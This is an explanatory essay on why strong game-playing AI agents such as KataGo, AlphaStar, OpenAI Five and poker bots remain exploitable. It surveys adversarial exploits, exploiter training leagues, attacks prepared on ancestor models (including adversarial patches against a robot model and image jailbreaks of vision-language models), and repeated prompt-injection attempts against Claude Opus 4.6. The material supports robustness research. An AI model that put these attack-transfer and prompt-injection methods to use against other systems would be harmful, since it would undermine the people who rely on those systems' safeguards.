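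### How far ahead of humans is KataGo?

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul. The conditions of the match and the way Shin played give no sign that KataGo had never been much stronger than humans or that Shin had found another exploit, though the result alone might suggest either.

Shin had a two-stone head start in every game. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, puts the head start at about 17 points. According to the same report, Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking.

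That last restriction could matter a lot. According to an estimate on KataGo's site, doubling a network's speed adds roughly 150 to 250 Elo points. By the Elo formula, a program would then score 19% to 30% against an otherwise identical one running twice as fast. The estimate comes from games between KataGo networks, so it may not carry over exactly to games against people. Still, a longer time limit would presumably have made KataGo harder to beat.

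After losing the first game badly, Shin won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. In the second, Shin chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early, to leave KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo still recovered ground, and Shin said afterwards that the game had seemed lost at one point. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), a South Korean newspaper report on the third game, attributes that win to securing territory and avoiding fights. That approach is almost the opposite of the cyclic attack, which depends on a long struggle between surrounded groups. Shin seems to have won by protecting the head start.

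KataGo recovered much of that head start even in the games it lost. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a report from Hong Kong, Shin began the third game 18.5 points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning. That percentage is presumably a Go program's estimate for a game in which both sides play like Go programs. By the end of the game, Shin's lead had shrunk by 7 points. In the second game, Shin gave back about 12 of the initial 17 points.

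Three games are too few to measure the difference precisely. If Shin's chance of winning each game had been only 20%, Shin would have won at least two of the three about 10% of the time. If it had been 90%, Shin would still have lost at least one about 27% of the time. The result is consistent with KataGo being around two stones stronger than the best human under these time limits, but the true gap could be somewhat larger or smaller.

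A lead of that size is large on equal terms but small compared with the effect of the exploit. Pelrine, an amateur, beat an earlier KataGo bot that had nine extra stones, while the best player in the world lost a game despite receiving two stones.

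## What have training leagues and public matches shown?

KataGo's developers could train it against loops only after someone else had discovered the flaw. DeepMind tried to find such flaws during the training of AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. It trained exploiter agents alongside the agents it wanted to make strong, solely to find weaknesses in them that training could then remove. People have since won games against AlphaStar, against a successor with better exploiters, and against two OpenAI programs for the game Dota 2 that had no exploiters.

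In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight in real time until one of them has lost every building. Players see only what is near their own units, so they have to send scouts to learn what the opponent is planning. Each player controls one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units. As in rock-paper-scissors, there is no single best strategy. A program that plays only against its latest self can therefore cycle through the same strategies, forgetting how to beat an earlier one as it learns to beat its current one.

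This forgetting may not show up in ratings. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) compared training methods in a simplified version of the game. Self-play alone produced an Elo rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 from a method that mixed self-play with games against past versions. But averaged over training, the self-play agent won only 46% of games against whichever of its past versions was hardest to beat, compared with 71% for the mixed method.

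### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind first trained networks to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games. Twelve agents started from these networks and then learned by playing in a league. Each agent periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the league, which the others could keep playing against.

DeepMind intended to use the three main agents, one for each race. A main agent played 35% of its games against the current main agents, 50% against frozen players from the league's whole history, and 15% against old main agents that it could no longer beat and past main exploiters.

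When a main agent picked a frozen opponent, it favoured those that beat it most often. If x is the agent's estimated chance of beating a player, that player gets a weight of (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates the choice on the hardest opponents. Suppose p is 1 and the agent beats three players 100%, 90% and 50% of the time. Their weights are 0, 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent never plays the first, plays the second in one game out of six, and the third in the other five. If it chose evenly among hundreds of players, it could ignore an exploiter that always beat it, because those losses would hardly lower its average. The weighting pushes the agent to do reasonably well against everybody, which should make it less exploitable, at least by strategies already in the league.

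The three main exploiters attacked only the main agents. A new exploiter usually loses to a strong main agent, so it needs a curriculum, as the Go adversary did. When its chance of winning was below 20%, it could practise against older copies of the main agents, mostly those near its own level. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, it left a frozen copy in the league and restarted from the network that imitated humans. An exploiter that carries on will probably refine the attack it already has, so the resets were meant to encourage variety by giving it a chance to find a different one.

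The six league exploiters played against frozen players of every kind, looking for a strategy that no player in the league could beat. Such a strategy reveals a shared blind spot, like the misjudgment of loops found in several Go programs. A league exploiter added a copy of itself to the league when it beat every player in more than 70% of games or ran out of time, and then had a 25% chance of being reset. The main exploiters did not attack the league exploiters, so a league exploiter's strategy could have serious weaknesses and still be useful.

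The league ran for 44 days, with 32 of Google's specialised AI chips for each of the twelve agents, and produced almost 900 players.

### Did the exploiters help?

To measure what the exploiters contributed, Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller leagues on a single map, with Protoss on both sides.

| Agents in the league | Elo rating of the main agents | Robustness score of the league |
|---|---|---|
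| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The robustness score is based on an imagined contest where each league uses the mix of its players that is hardest to exploit. A league scores well if its mix beats the other league's players and no mix from the other league can beat it by much. The rise in Elo is smaller than it looks because the paper's formula uses e where the chess formula uses 10. A 284-point lead therefore means winning about 67% of games, compared with 84% on the chess scale.

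Exploiters made the agents harder to beat for the opponents in these tests, but those opponents came from similar training. The opponents that Vinyals and colleagues used to calculate the ratings included league exploiters from AlphaStar's full league. The tests did not include a new adversary trained against the finished agents. The Go researchers kept finding weaknesses in repaired versions of KataGo by training such adversaries.

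As the full 44-day run went on, the main exploiters did worse, and the main agents did better against 17 test strategies not used in training. Vinyals and colleagues take both trends as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust.

The exploiters' decline could also mean that they were no longer searching well. Huang, Wu and colleagues reported a similar decline in their own reconstruction of AlphaStar in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023). They suggest that an exploiter that explores freely from a human starting point increasingly struggles to counter a strong opponent. If so, weaknesses could remain after the exploiters stop finding them.

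AlphaStar's games against the public support this second reading. DeepMind had it play anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service, where the final version won 61 of 90 games and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind estimated that 50 to 100 players worldwide could probably still beat it (Fortune, 2019). Some of them may have been better at StarCraft, but Huang and colleagues point to recorded games in which players from the top league beat AlphaStar easily with uncommon strategies. One was the Cannon Rush, in which a Protoss player builds gun towers beside the opponent's base early in the game. AlphaStar rarely scouted effectively, which left it open to surprise attacks like this.

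DeepMind had included a Cannon Rush among its 17 test strategies, so AlphaStar's improving results across the whole set did not make it safe against each strategy. Agents in an earlier AlphaStar league had favoured such rushes before abandoning them as training progressed, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), its announcement of the program.

The Battle.net games can't show how often a determined opponent could have repeated such a win, because the players did not know whom they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games did not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

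### Giving exploiters a goal

Huang and colleagues built ROA-Star, a program in which most exploiters get a particular strategy to try. They took 193 strategies from human games, each defined mainly by the first 20 buildings and units a player makes.

Some of these exploiters start as copies of the main agent and practise only one strategy, chosen because the main agent already wins with it often. This focus means they can perfect their control of individual units and exploit small mistakes in the main agent's fighting. Others start from human play and practise a strategy that the main agent carries out badly, which suggests it has not explored that strategy much. They earn rewards for making the right things in the right order. On six such openings, exploiters trained with AlphaStar's rewards never learned the last step, while the new exploiters got it right in 50% to 80% of the attempts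 that reached it.

The researchers trained ROA-Star and the reconstructed AlphaStar for ten days with the same computing resources, then tested both main agents against every player from both leagues. AlphaStar won 70% of games on average but only 1% against its toughest opponent. ROA-Star won 84% on average and 44% against its toughest. The exploiters account for only part of the difference, since ROA-Star also learns to predict the opponent's strategy and earns rewards for scouting. But in shorter experiments, adding just the new exploiters to AlphaStar made it more robust, and they worked better than exploiters with randomly chosen strategies.

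Huang and colleagues then invited three top professionals to look for weaknesses in a version of ROA-Star with 50 days of training. Each played 20 games in two sets of ten, a week apart, and could study recordings in between. Two chose to be paid more for wins than for losses. ROA-Star took an early lead against all three, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played. It finished 10–10 against two and beat the third 12–8.

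The researchers conclude that nobody found a strategy that could keep beating ROA-Star. That is a much better result than KataGo's against the cyclic attack. But ROA-Star finished 10–10 after leading, so it must have lost more than half of its later games against those two players. Twenty games are too few to estimate its long-run win rate.

### MaNa's win

AlphaStar lost a well-known game in January 2019, months before it appeared on Battle.net. In private matches the previous month, it had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by 5–0 each. The games magazine The Escapist pointed out that DeepMind used a different agent for each game, so a player who spotted a weakness could not exploit it again against the same agent. The agents could also see every visible part of the map at once, whereas a person has to move a camera around it.

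MaNa then played a live game against a new agent that also had to move a camera. While AlphaStar was marching a huge army towards MaNa's base, MaNa flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base. According to The Escapist, AlphaStar could have ignored them and continued its attack, but it brought the whole army home to deal with them. MaNa went on to win.

In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) suspects that the camera and a lack of training were mainly to blame. The new agent had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. The December agents had won 94% of their training games against agents trained for about as long as the new one.

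The other possibility is that AlphaStar had easily exploitable flaws all along, and that MaNa worked out how to use one. Korzekwa finds this hard to dismiss because Battle.net players later shared games in which an opponent they took to be AlphaStar made similar mistakes, such as trapping itself in its base with its own buildings or sticking to tactics that weren't working. The camera-using agent was also almost as strong on DeepMind's internal ratings as one without the camera restriction, and well above MaNa's level.

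AlphaStar may have won its earlier games in large part because of its speed. Korzekwa found that it sometimes averaged more than 500 precise commands per minute for several seconds of fighting, and he found no clear case of a human professional doing the same. A program could be superhuman at controlling units in battle and still have poor judgement about when to turn an army around. We can't tell from a single game whether MaNa's trick would have kept working.

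### A Dota bot and a thousand challengers

A Dota 2 player controls one character, called a hero. Each side also has towers that defend the way to its base, and weak, computer-controlled soldiers called creeps that march towards the enemy base. Two teams of five usually play each other, but there is also a one-on-one version.

*More on Dota 2* (OpenAI, 2017) reports that OpenAI's one-on-one bot beat several leading professionals in August 2017. It beat Arteezy 10–0, former world champion Dendi 2–0, and Sumail, whom OpenAI describes as the top one-on-one player, 6–0. Sumail called the bot unbeatable. OpenAI then set it up at an event where players could try to beat it by any means. They played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit.

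One way to beat the bot was to get its creeps to chase the player's hero as soon as they appeared. After several waves, dozens of creeps were following the hero around the map, and the bot eventually lost its tower to the steady damage. Another was to buy two cheap items that made the hero much faster than the bot's at the start of the game, get an early kill, and use that advantage to kill the bot again. The last was to kill the bot at the very beginning by landing three to five hits in quick succession with a hard-to-aim spell.

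Dragging creeps around the map is the exploit most similar to the cyclic attack in Go, because it wins by creating a strange situation that the bot handles badly. The spell attack took a lot of skill, and the players who managed it, rated 6,000 to 7,000, were among the best in the world by ordinary standards. But they were weaker than Sumail (rated 8,300) and Arteezy (10,000), professionals who had lost every game to the bot. OpenAI does not give a success rate for any of the exploits.

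OpenAI had already repaired a similar weakness that week. The professional player Pajkatt had beaten an early version by buying an unusual healing item and baiting the bot into a fight it expected to win. The bot had never faced an opponent with that item so early, so OpenAI added it to the training games. OpenAI expected that similar changes could fix the three later exploits.

Self-play also exposed and fixed one weakness without human help. A new version of the bot began losing a lot of health early in each game because it had learned to bait copies of itself into attacking. With further training, the copies learned not to take the bait. Self-play exposed this weakness because the bot had started using the trick itself, but it would be much slower to expose a trick like leading creeps around the map, which a bot that plays to win in the normal way has little reason to try.

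### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI Five played the full five-a-side game of Dota 2, but with only 17 of the 117 heroes and without certain items. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) explains that the system played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions. The training games also randomly varied the heroes and items to prepare it for more situations.

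In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions, two games to none. OpenAI (2019) then opened it to the public for four days in an event called Arena, partly to find out how exploitable it was. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI switched off the system's learning for the event, so every team faced the same opponent.

OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42 of them, to 29 different teams, which gives its widely reported win rate of 99.4%. But in 3,140 of its 7,215 wins, the human team abandoned the game. Of the 4,117 games that people finished, OpenAI Five lost about 1%. Most teams that quit presumably did so because they were losing, so leaving those games out makes OpenAI Five look somewhat weaker than it was.

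Both percentages describe the bot's results against an average challenger, and most challengers did not study it for long. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reported that players spent an average of two and a half hours against it. The most successful team's results matter more for judging whether the bot could be exploited. That team won ten games, as Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) also reported.

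ONE Esports, a gaming news site, gives the most detailed account of how the team beat OpenAI Five. The players avoided group fights, which OpenAI Five excelled at, and spread out to attack along different paths. They killed OpenAI Five's creeps before the creeps could reach the team's base. Buildings are much harder to destroy when the attacker has no creeps nearby, so OpenAI Five could not break through. The players also used invisibility to attack buildings and escape, which OpenAI Five had not learned to deal with. Finally, they bought items that do extra damage to buildings and quickly destroyed the Ancient, the structure that decides the game, because OpenAI Five was slow to defend it.

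ONE Esports describes the ten wins as a streak. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The team had probably found a way to beat OpenAI Five most of the time, although the world champions had lost both of their games against it. These players may also have been very good, and their plan took coordination and several kinds of skill. It was more a style of play that avoided OpenAI Five's strengths than a single trick.

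The other 28 winning teams had only 32 wins between them, so few of them won more than once, even though players were sharing what they learned about OpenAI Five's weaknesses online. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against human-programmed bots. The results are consistent with that, at least over the four days of play. The cyclic attack in Go was much easier to pass on, since people who learned it could beat one program after another.

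Some of OpenAI Five's weaknesses came from hand-written scripts, which controlled parts of its play, including the order in which its heroes bought items. Brockman said that more training would not fix these weaknesses. He thought that OpenAI Five could still learn to handle invisibility, but OpenAI ended its training the day after Arena closed.

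## Why do strong agents keep blind spots?

KataGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five did most or all of their training against copies of themselves or related agents. Wang and colleagues point out that idealised versions of this training, known as self-play, provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can exploit a player who follows an equilibrium strategy.

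A program that trains only against its latest version can keep cycling through the same strategies, as in StarCraft. In fictitious play, an idealised version of self-play that George Brown proposed in 1951, the program responds to its entire history instead. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it might start with one round of rock and then play paper until the history contains enough paper for scissors to do better. It then plays scissors for a longer stretch, and rock for a longer one still. The switching never ends, but the shares of the three options in the history approach a third each. A player who picks at random from that history becomes almost impossible to exploit.

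*ApproxED* (2023) reports that, in practice, earlier techniques for finding equilibria usually cycle or diverge in games where players choose from a continuous range of actions.

### What the proofs assume

The convergence proofs assume that the program finds good enough responses everywhere in the game and stores its strategy accurately. A Go program can't do either, because Go has far too many positions for it to store a separate answer for each. Its network has to estimate how to play most positions from the ones it was trained on.

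A theorem in *DeepStack* (2017), the paper on a poker program of that name, puts a limit on the damage such guesses can do. The program looks ahead a limited distance and then relies on an estimate of what the rest of the hand is worth. Its exploitability is at most

(d + 1)k/√T + (2d + 1)jε

where d is the number of times it has recalculated its strategy during the hand, T is the number of rounds of computation it uses each time, ε is a limit on the error in its estimates, and k and j are constants that depend on the game. More computation shrinks the first term, although halving it takes four times as many rounds. The second term stays the same however long the program calculates. The limit on the error also has to hold wherever the program uses its estimates, including in situations that an opponent has steered it into. Training a network to be accurate on average doesn't ensure this.

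In an early version of the AlphaZero experiments by Timbers and colleagues, the adversary in Go did not pass until the board was almost full. Both players then passed, and AlphaZero lost a game that its network had rated as a certain win. As with the passing trick used against KataGo, AlphaZero would have won under human scoring. The researchers' best guess is that AlphaZero made this error because it had met boards like this only at the very start of its self-play training and had since forgotten that they lead to a loss.

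Search didn't prevent AlphaZero's mistake, because the network assigned passing such a low probability that the search left it unexplored until the very end. In one case, further search lowered the estimated value of passing from 1.0 to 0.23, but by then so much of the search had gone to that move that AlphaZero passed anyway.

In self-play, a program's opponents share its misjudgements. If KataGo misjudges a threatened loop as safe, its copy does too and is unlikely to attack it. KataGo then doesn't lose training games because of the mistake, so training doesn't correct it. This may be why the transformer-based Go program, which also learned by self-play, misjudged loops too. Playing against past versions adds some variety, but they are likely to have the same blind spot, which is why DeepMind added exploiter agents to AlphaStar's league.

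### The spinning top

Even if self-play is imperfect, cycles might matter less as players improve. Czarnecki and colleagues propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height stands for skill, and width for the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everybody. It is wide in the middle, where players of similar skill have many styles, each good against some and bad against others.

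The proof that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies helps explain why the middle is so wide. Two players can use their early moves as a code to tell each other which strategy they are following, then win or lose on purpose according to a table they both know. This can produce any pattern of wins and losses, as long as either player can still win when the exchange ends. These strategies waste moves, so they are far from the tip.

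To test the hypothesis, the researchers generated about 1,000 players for each of several games, mostly by varying how far a search program looked ahead. They found the mix of players that was hardest to exploit, set those players aside as the top cluster, and repeated this with the rest. The clusters were largest at medium skill and smaller at low and high skill. Blotto, a game that theorists study but few people play for fun, did not fit this pattern because the number of strategies a player has to mix kept growing with skill.

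The shape affects how many different opponents a program needs in training. It needs a varied set to climb through the wide part, but fewer as the top narrows. A program that starts high up, because it can search or has learned from human games, might need hardly any variety. If KataGo were near the tip, self-play should have been enough to make it hard for a weak player to beat.

Wang and colleagues point out that the Go result is hard to reconcile with this view. In the strictest version of the hypothesis, strategies form layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. All members of a cycle must then belong to the same layer. KataGo, the adversary and the amateurs form a cycle, so that layer would have to include everyone from beginners to a program far better than any human.

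For real games, Czarnecki and colleagues propose a looser version, in which a higher cluster outranks a lower one as a whole, but a single strategy from the lower cluster can still beat one from the higher. The Go result fits this version, under which being in a higher cluster doesn't guarantee a win against any particular opponent from a lower one. KataGo is far better than humans, but it may also be far from the tip, which represents perfect play.

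The tests could hardly have revealed a weakness like KataGo's in any case. They used Go on a 3-by-3 board, which has no room for the cyclic attack, and the researchers did not train any of the search-based players to exploit another. The researchers knew that training can produce strategies that meet the training goal but are easy to exploit, and they cite OpenAI Five and AlphaStar as examples. The spinning top may well describe how ordinary players of a game compare, but not necessarily how they fare against an adversary trained to exploit them.

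### Why attack can be easier than mastery

To master a game, a player needs a good answer to everything an opponent might do. If each side makes 20 moves, with ten options each time, a complete winning strategy has to cover 10^20 sequences of opponent moves.

Suppose the opponent is a program that always makes the same move in the same position. Each of the attacker's moves then has only one possible reply, so the game becomes a puzzle for one player. The solution is a list of 20 moves. Anyone can check it by playing it once, and it will work every time until the program changes. Finding a winning list may still be hard, since there are 10^20 possible lists.

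Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, draws a similar distinction. If the opponent's replies are quick to compute, the puzzle is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. For many families of games, working out who wins against a perfect opponent is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and is thought to contain much harder problems, though nobody has proved this.

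The attacker loses much of this advantage if the opponent plays at random. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, explains a result from Christos Papadimitriou's "Games against Nature" (1985), which considers a player whose opponent chooses every move by tossing coins. In general, deciding whether the player can win at least half the time is just as hard as deciding whether the player can beat a strategic opponent. A single list of moves is no longer a solution, because the player needs a plan for every way the coins might fall. Even a rough answer can be hard to compute. For some games of this kind, Feigenbaum explains, it is PSPACE-hard to tell whether the best strategy always wins or almost never does.

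These results concern the hardest cases in families of games, so a particular random opponent can still be easy to beat. The rock-heavy player in rock-paper-scissors chooses at random and still loses to an opponent who always plays paper. Randomness protects an agent from a memorised sequence of moves, but it helps much less if the agent makes the same kind of mistake whichever moves it picks. The cyclic attack was a flexible plan that a person could learn and adapt, so varying KataGo's moves would probably not have stopped it.

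### Poker

Poker players have to randomise, because an opponent could otherwise read their cards from their bets. Poker programs have ranged from extremely exploitable to almost perfectly safe, depending largely on how much of the game they approximate.

In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player holds two hidden cards and can bet any number of chips. The game has more than 10^160 decision points, so the leading programs of the mid-2010s solved a simplified version that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. They then matched each real situation to the closest one in the simplified game.

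In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) attacked four no-limit poker programs, including the second- and third-placed entries in that year's main computer poker competition. Their simple attacker runs the opposing program to see how that program would act with each hand it could hold, and uses this to update the probability of each hand as the betting goes on. The attacker then makes whichever bet would earn the most if nobody bet again.

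Every program lost more than 3.18 big blinds per hand to this attacker. (The big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the scale of the game.) Folding every hand without looking at the cards would have lost only 0.75. When the top three programs in the competition played each other, the margins were all below 0.024 big blinds per hand, less than a hundredth of what each lost to the attacker. The competition's ranking also did not reflect how exploitable each program was. Act1, the least exploitable of the four, had lost to Slumbot.

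Most of the loss came from treating different hands as identical. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but had learned only a few bet sizes. An ideal attacker who stuck to those sizes could win just 0.09 big blinds per hand. Their simple attacker won 2.4 by using other sizes, so distinguishing every hand had not made the program any less dependent on the bet sizes it had learned.

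The limit version of the game allows only fixed bet sizes, which reduces it to about 10^14 decision points. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) reported that this version was essentially solved. The method, CFR+, is a form of self-play. At every decision point, it keeps a score for each action, based on how much better that action would have done than the strategy it used. It then shifts towards the actions with the highest scores.

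CFR+ meets the assumptions that fail in Go. It updated every decision point in each round of training, so it learned from even the rarest situations, and it stored a separate strategy for each instead of relying on a network to generalise. This took about 900 years of processor time and 11 terabytes of storage. The strategy loses less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand to a perfect attacker, over 3,000 times less than the no-limit programs lost to a simple attacker. Someone who exploited it perfectly for 12 hours a day over 70 years would have about a one in twenty chance of finishing behind.

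Giving up some of this safety can let an agent win more. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) point out in *AlphaExploitem* that equilibrium play cannot lose on average but misses winnings against flawed opponents. They trained a program to recognise such opponents from past hands and exploit them. In Leduc hold'em, a simple form of poker played with a six-card deck, it won about 1.0 big blind per hand against them, compared with 0.5 for a similar program trained only against its own past versions.

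The new program was also competitive against equilibrium opponents, but this is weak evidence that it is hard to exploit, because equilibrium players don't search for an opponent's flaws.

### Tests in other games

Researchers have since trained attackers against agents in games that nobody has solved. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) built an agent called Solly for a small version of Liar's Poker. In this bluffing game, players bid on how often a digit appears across everyone's hidden hands. Solly's training method is designed to approach an equilibrium in two-player games. Solly won 48% of 100 two-player hands against experts who had played for high stakes on Wall Street, and 44% of 1,000 hands against an agent trained to exploit it.

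In the three-player version, an attacker won about 1.0 unit per round against Solly early in its training, but only about 0.25 later in training. It could have won at most 2 through successful bids. Training had removed most of the weakness that this attacker could find. A larger attacker did no better, although another method might. The equilibrium guarantee doesn't cover three players, so further training wouldn't necessarily reduce the attacker's winnings to zero.

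*Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis by Ding (2026), reports much worse results for the fighting game Street Fighter II. Ding trained agents by five methods, including a league with exploiters like AlphaStar's, then froze the best agent from each and trained new attackers against it. The attackers won between 88% and 100% of games on average, whatever the method. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and using well-timed low kicks.

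The agents' ratings barely predicted how vulnerable they were to attackers. Among agents that played on the left of the screen, the best league-trained agent had an Elo rating of 1,682, and the best agent trained by the simplest form of self-play had 1,082. With that gap, the first should score about 97% against the second, but attackers beat the first in 94% of games and the second in 96%. None of these agents was superhuman, and most were rated below the game's built-in opponent, so the thesis can't show whether much stronger play would have helped.

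A failed attack does not prove that an agent is safe. Timbers and colleagues attacked successive versions of a chess program. Their attacker beat the version from 50,000 training steps but none from 100,000 steps or later. The program was still only moderately strong for chess software. The researchers suspect that their attacker failed because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from.

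Lisý and Bowling's results also depended heavily on the attacker. Against the same poker program, one of the four, the attacker won 0.6 big blinds per hand when it bet from the start and 5.1 when it had to wait for the last two rounds of betting.

An incumbent would almost certainly have blind spots too, though they might be small, since training can shrink them a great deal. Nobody could tell how small they were from the incumbent's general ability or from a few failed attacks.

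## What conditions did the game exploits depend on?

A challenger must find an incumbent's blind spot before it can use it. The people and programs that found exploits in games usually worked against a target that did not change. They could query it, meaning they could see how it responded to inputs they chose, and they could try as often as they liked without penalty for losing. A challenger might have none of these advantages, and not every game contest offered all of them.

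| Contest | Did the target stay fixed? | Could attackers query it? | Attempts | Cost of losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on KataGo | Yes | Yes, on any position | A long training run | None |
| Same adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo | Yes | No | 274 games, with no further training | None |
| Dota bot, 2017 | Unclear; OpenAI had changed it earlier that week | Only by playing it | Over 1,000 games | None |
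| OpenAI Five Arena | Yes, for four days | Only by playing it | 7,257 games | None |
| Final AlphaStar on Battle.net | Yes | No; opponents did not know whom they faced | 90 games | Some rating points |

The attack on KataGo had every condition in its favour and was the most reliable exploit. AlphaStar's opponents had the fewest conditions in their favour. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar's games did not test how well opponents could exploit it over repeated play. Its good record therefore doesn't show that it was harder to exploit than KataGo.

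### A target that changes

An exploit that works against one version of a program may work less well against another. Wang and colleagues trained one adversary against the newest KataGo network and another against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Each did better against the network it had trained on. For much of its training, the adversary that used the passing trick beat both networks in over 90% of games, but as it specialised in beating the newest one, its win rate against the older one fell to about 22%.

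Deliberately repairing a weakness does more to stop an exploit. After KataGo had trained on loops for five months, the original cyclic adversary won none of 50 games against it at 32 visits. The adversary recovered only after further training against the repaired network, and even then it won only 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. Without access to that network, the researchers would still have known that KataGo misjudged loops, but not which loops still worked against it.

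Developers also change their systems as part of ordinary development. The professional player Sumail lost every game to OpenAI's newest one-on-one Dota bot but, according to OpenAI, went 2–1 against the previous day's version. Berner and colleagues describe more than twenty major changes to OpenAI Five in ten months. They then trained a successor for two months, and it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. An attacker who prepares slowly may therefore find an exploit only after the system has been replaced.

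### Preparing on a copy or a relative

A challenger with a copy of the incumbent could prepare without contacting it. The incumbent's developers might have published its weights (the numbers a network learns in training) before it became entrenched, or someone might have stolen them. Perhaps more likely, the challenger would have only a related model, such as an earlier public model from which developers built the incumbent.

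There is some evidence from Go that an attacker can make use of a relative of the target model. The adversary trained against KataGo won between 2.5% and 6.1% of its games against three programs that it had never queried. There is much more evidence from image recognition, where attackers make small changes to a picture so that a model misclassifies it. Developers of such models often start from a public "backbone", a network already trained on a large collection of images, and adapt it to their own task.

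In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) adapted 21 families of backbones into 352 classifiers. In about 20,000 comparisons, they prepared attacks on one classifier and tried them on another built from the same backbone. They also tested a cruder attack that used only the backbone, altering each image in small steps to push the backbone's internal representation of it away from that of the original. The backbone attack worked better than a strong method that queries the target, and often almost as well as attacks with full access to the target's weights. It needed no queries, whereas query-based methods can need 1,000 to 100,000 per image.

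The same approach can disrupt robots. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on OpenVLA, a model that chooses a robot's movements from a camera image and a written instruction. The researchers designed a patch covering 5% of the image, using only the public model that OpenVLA was built on. In simulation, OpenVLA completed 69% of its tasks without a patch, 49% with a patch of random noise, and 33% with the designed patch.

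The model used to design the patch had to be closely related to the target. A patch designed on a model with the same language network as OpenVLA but a different vision system reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 44%, and one designed on a more distantly related model was no more effective than noise. Another robot model, π0.5, completed about 94% of its tasks with either noise or a patch designed on the model it was built from. Its developers had changed much of the original network during training. It also refines each movement over several steps, which may smooth out the disturbance.

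*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) also found that attacks on one deepfake detector worked more often on another if the two shared their early training. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested images designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. These images worked on a new model only when the researchers had prepared them on large groups of models highly similar to it.

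Defences can also make systems more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that when developers train systems towards similar robust behaviour, even simple attacks on one may work on the others. This argument covers only defences of the same type.

Most of this evidence concerns altered images, which are much simpler than a plan for defeating an opponent. An incumbent that kept training itself would also become less like any old copy or ancestor, as π0.5 did. If the challenger and the incumbent share an ancestor, the incumbent can also use that ancestor to look for the challenger's weaknesses.

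### Many attempts

An attacker with enough free attempts hardly needs a good exploit. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and about 300 give 95%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and it can badly overstate the attacker's chances when they aren't. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the incumbent has a certain flaw, and that if it does, each attempt to exploit the flaw has a 10% chance of success. A challenger's first attempt then has a 1% chance of success. The formula would give a hundred attempts a 63% chance of at least one success, but the chance is only about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that the flaw doesn't exist.

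Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar shortfall in tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. According to VentureBeat, when the model was operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 98% after 20 attempts and nearly 100% after 200. The actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

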